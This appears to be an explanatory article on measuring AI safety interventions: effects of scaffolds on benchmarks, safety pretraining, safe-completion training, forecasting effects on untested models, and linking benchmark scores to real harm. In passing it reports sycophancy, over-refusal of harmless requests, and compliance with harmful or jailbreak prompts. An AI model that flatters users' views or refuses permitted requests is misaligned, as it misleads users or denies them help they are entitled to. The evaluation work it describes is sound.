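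Before collecting the data, Gringras chose 2 points as the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The average effects of ReAct (95% confidence interval −1.2 to −0.2) and the multi-agent scaffold (−1.3 to 0.0) were within that margin, so Gringras concluded that both scaffolds were practically equivalent to no scaffold. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe response for every 14 cases.

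The equivalence holds for the average of the six models. The multi-agent scaffold changed the results of three of them by more than 2 points, worsening two and improving one. Effects on single tests were larger. The scaffold lowered GPT-5.2's score on BBQ, the test of social bias, by 11.9 points. A company that uses GPT-5.2 would be wrong to conclude from the average that adding a critic is harmless.

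### How much of the loss was real

Most of the degradation under map-reduce occurred on two multiple-choice tests, BBQ and TruthfulQA. Gringras traced the questions through the scaffold and found that at most 4% of the sub-questions included the answer options. The model therefore worked on nearly all of the sub-questions without seeing the options, then had to choose an answer from them at the end.

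To measure how much this mattered, Gringras changed the scaffold so that every sub-question included the answer options, then reran a sample of cases from the two tests. This recovered 89% of the loss in Opus, 73% in Mistral, 64% in DeepSeek and 40% in GPT-5.2. Llama, which had lost little, did slightly worse. Few people attach a list of possible answers to their questions, so the recovered part of the loss is mostly an artefact of the test.

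The remaining loss was 1.5 points in Opus, 5.0 in Mistral, 8.7 in GPT-5.2 and 10.8 in DeepSeek. Gringras attributes it to a real disruption of the models' reasoning. But that is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the paper, in which five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Within each form, map-reduce typically changed the results by less than 2 points. If map-reduce disrupted reasoning as much as the first experiment implies, the loss on the multiple-choice questions should have been larger. So the size of any real loss is uncertain, although the artefact is well established.

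The question format mattered more than the scaffold. On BBQ, 83.0% of multiple-choice answers were safe, compared with 99.2% of open-ended ones, because models more often answered that a passage didn't contain enough information when they could write freely. A developer could therefore make a model appear much less biased just by changing the question format.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

On sycophancy, map-reduce slightly raised the average share of answers that resisted the user's opinion, from 29.2% to 31.8%. But the share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% in Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% in Llama. The questions had two options, so random guessing would score about 50%. More randomness alone could therefore explain Llama's improvement but not Opus's decline.

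Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Each original question began with a description of the user, including details such as political views. Opus copied such details into sub-questions for 50% of the original questions, and Llama did so for 26%. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of cases where it had copied the details and 46.0% of cases where it hadn't. For Llama, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%.

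Models that copied these details more often tended to lose more from map-reduce (a rank correlation of 0.89, though among only six models), and all six did worse on the questions where they had copied details. But those questions may be the ones that tend to draw sycophantic answers anyway. Comparing each answer with the same model's direct answer to the same question removes most of that problem. When the models had copied no such details, map-reduce changed 326 of 1,977 answers from sycophantic to independent and 195 from independent to sycophantic. When they had copied details, it changed 106 of 1,023 answers to independent and 161 to sycophantic. An experimenter could test the explanation by deleting the details from the sub-questions and leaving the rest of the scaffold unchanged.

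Gringras did run such an experiment on the wording of the scaffold's instructions. As the instructions to check for bias became more insistent, BBQ scores tended to fall, because the models abandoned correct answers. The strongest version lowered scores by 2.3 points in Opus and 22.0 in Mistral, with the other four models in between. Similar instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores by 0.4 to 18.7 points. In these experiments the direction of the effect was the same in all six models, but its size in one model poorly predicted its size in another.

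### Training only on safe text

Adding a scaffold leaves the model unchanged, so developers can test the same model with and without it. To test a training method, they have to train at least two models that differ only in that method, which costs far more.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether training only on harmless text makes a model safer, using small models of 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, trained models on different selections of it and then taught all of the models to refuse harmful requests. At that point, nearly all attempts to get harmful answers failed, whichever selection the model had been trained on.

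The differences appeared after the models had further training on ordinary maths problems. Developers often adapt models in this way, and earlier research had found that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

| Text used in the original training | Harmful requests that succeeded after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (rated 0) | 43.8% |
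| Safest text, plus less safe text rewritten with context and warnings | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model 5 points worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. Results improved when they put the material back in rewritten form, which fits that explanation. But the safest text was also less varied, and that could have caused the drop instead. The figures also appear to come from one training run for each selection, so some of the 5 points could be chance. The 18.8-point gap between the first and last rows is much harder to explain by chance.

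Each row also includes the additions from the rows before it, so it shows the effect of a new addition given the earlier ones. According to the paper, the moral lessons produced the largest gain, but the refusals lowered the success rate by 8.5 points and the moral lessons by 5.1. These models are too small to show whether filtering would have the same effect on the much larger ones that companies sell.

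### Must a safer model be less helpful?

Stricter models also tend to refuse more harmless requests, so a developer might conclude that making a model safer will make it less helpful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) by training two versions of one model. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data the same.

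One version learned to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The other learned from a score for the response itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors range from 0 to 1, so an unsafe response scores zero however useful it is. A safe response scores higher if it helps the user, either by answering as far as the safety rules allow or by suggesting a harmless alternative.

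Yuan and colleagues compared the versions on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. Automatic graders rated the new version safer on prompts where the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. They also rated it more helpful, and on malicious prompts the gain was more than one point on a four-point scale. That gain partly reflects the scale, on which a flat refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with useful alternatives gets a higher one.

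The automatic graders rated helpfulness only for responses they considered safe, so the two versions' averages could cover different prompts, which makes the comparison less reliable. Human reviewers avoided this problem by comparing both versions' responses to each of 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the new version's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version's 30%.

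In this model, then, developers could increase helpfulness without a clear loss of safety. But the experiment compared two training methods, so it doesn't show that a model can refuse more without becoming less helpful. A developer who keeps the older method and makes it stricter may still produce a model that refuses more harmless requests.

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3, which had the old kind of safety training, with GPT-5, which had the new kind. Reviewers rated 85% of o3's responses safe and 90% of GPT-5's. This gap is larger than in the controlled pair, but it includes the effects of every other difference between the two products.

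### Forecasting the effect on an untested model

Sometimes a company has to decide before it can run the experiment, for instance because the model isn't available yet. Suppose researchers have tested an intervention on many models, and it lowers the rate of harmful responses by 5 percentage points on average. The true effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 6 points (both figures are invented). If the effects follow a normal distribution, an effect of zero is 5/6, or about 0.83, standard deviations away from the average. About 20% of the distribution lies beyond that point, so the intervention would increase the rate of harmful responses in about one new model in five.

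A confidence interval for the average can hide this risk. If the researchers tested 36 models and measured each effect exactly, the standard error of the average would be 6/√36, or 1 point, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −7 to −3. The 95% prediction interval for the effect on a new model would run from about −17 to +7. Testing hundreds more models would narrow the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval.

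The forecast depends most on the assumption that the new model resembles those tested, as if it were drawn at random from the same population. That assumption is doubtful if the new model was trained by a different method or if most of the tested models belong to one family. The forecast also assumes that the company uses the model for similar tasks and defines harm in the same way.

The standard deviation of 6 points must describe variation in the true effects. If the researchers measured each effect with a standard error of 3 points, their estimates would have a standard deviation of 6.7, and using that figure would give a risk of 23%. The forecast also treats the average and the standard deviation as known. If both were estimated from only six models, the risk would be about 24%.

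The map-reduce results show how wide such a forecast can be with real data. The average effect was −7.3 points, and the standard deviation across the six models was also 7.3. The published confidence interval, −8.1 to −6.4, describes the average for those six models. For a seventh model, the same method gives a 95% range of about −27 to +13, and about a one-in-five chance that map-reduce would improve its score. Two of the six models lost more than 15 points and two barely changed, so the effects don't look normally distributed and even this forecast is rough.

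Even a small test of the new model can estimate the effect more precisely than the forecast. In Gringras's data, adding a scaffold changed the classification of about 15% of responses. At that rate, a test of 170 prompts under both conditions has a standard error of about 3 points. Suppose that harmful responses rise by 1 point in such a test of the invented intervention. Weighting the test and the forecast by their precision gives the test a weight of 36/(36 + 9), or 80%. The estimated effect is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5), or −0.2 points, and the chance that the intervention makes the model worse rises from 20% to 47%.

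### Upgrades that make particular tasks worse

Even when an average describes the right model, it can mislead a user who cares about particular tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied three upgrades in OpenAI's series of models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 public test questions, 50 times each, on graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions.

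Repeating each question let Xu and Wu separate real changes from luck. Suppose an upgrade lowers the chance of a correct answer to one question from 90% to 60%. With one attempt per model, a researcher would see a correct answer become wrong only 36% of the time. With 50 attempts per model, the drop is nearly four times its standard error. Xu and Wu also allowed for the number of questions tested and ignored changes too small to matter in practice. They then shuffled the labels showing which model had given which answer, to see how many changes would appear by chance.

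In all three subjects, each of the three upgrades reliably improved performance on some questions and reliably worsened it on others. Performance got reliably worse on as many as 8.3% of the questions where the average score rose, by up to 7.3 percentage points, and reliably better on as many as 10.7% where the average fell.

These questions test ability, so the percentages may not carry over to safety. The results also don't show which part of an upgrade caused a decline, but a company can decide whether to switch without knowing the cause. It can keep a set of its most important prompts and run each one many times on the old and new versions.

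### From benchmark results to harm in use

A benchmark result is a surrogate for harm to people, and it can fail as other surrogates do. An intervention that reduces harmful responses on a benchmark may therefore not reduce harm to people. The result also leaves out how often users make each kind of request and how bad the consequences are.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harms. To make the results more informative, they propose multiplying the failure rate by how common each kind of request is:

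calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. The shares of queries come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Type of request | Benchmark prompts not refused | Share of real queries | Expected unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
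| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The failure rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but the model is expected to answer almost ten times as many requests about sexual content as about violence. Suppose a change in training lowers the failure rate for self-harm by 2 points and raises it for sexual content by 1 point. The average failure rate across the four categories would fall, but per 100,000 queries, the model would answer one fewer request about self-harm and 59 more about sexual content. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse one kind of response is than the other, which the formula doesn't include.

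The formula also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts in the same category. Benchmark designers write their prompts to be harmful, whereas many real requests about sex or violence are harmless and should be answered. The 1,150 is therefore a count of responses that might cause concern, and the number that harm anyone could be far smaller.

Persistent users can weaken the link in the other direction. If a model complies with 10% of harmful prompts, and each rewording of a request is an independent attempt, someone who tries 50 times has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the rate to 5% lowers that chance only to 92%, although it halves the chance for someone who tries once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why halving a benchmark's failure rate need not halve the harm.

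Yu and colleagues estimate a financial loss from one benchmark result. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of a benchmark's prompts about copyright. They assume that about 1% of queries are attempts to get copyrighted material by a jailbreak, that 0.2% of failures lead to legal action, and that a service receives 3.6 million queries a year. This gives about 0.4 cases a year and, at an average of $31,591 in damages, an expected annual cost of about $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten. The estimate is probably too high because the 1% covers jailbreak attempts of every kind. They offer it as an illustration, and an error in any assumption would change it proportionally.

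The potential harm from a model depends partly on how many people use it. Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. After allowing for severity and for how many teenagers use each company's chatbot, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. This difference reflects ChatGPT's much larger audience, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT is 14 times as dangerous for a teenager choosing between the two.

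A developer could measure the effect on harm more directly by giving the changed model to a random selection of users and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's. If serious harm followed one conversation in 100,000, the developer would need about 4.7 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half, and more if the same users came back repeatedly. Large services have that many conversations, but finding out about the harm is harder because much of it happens after the user has closed the chat.
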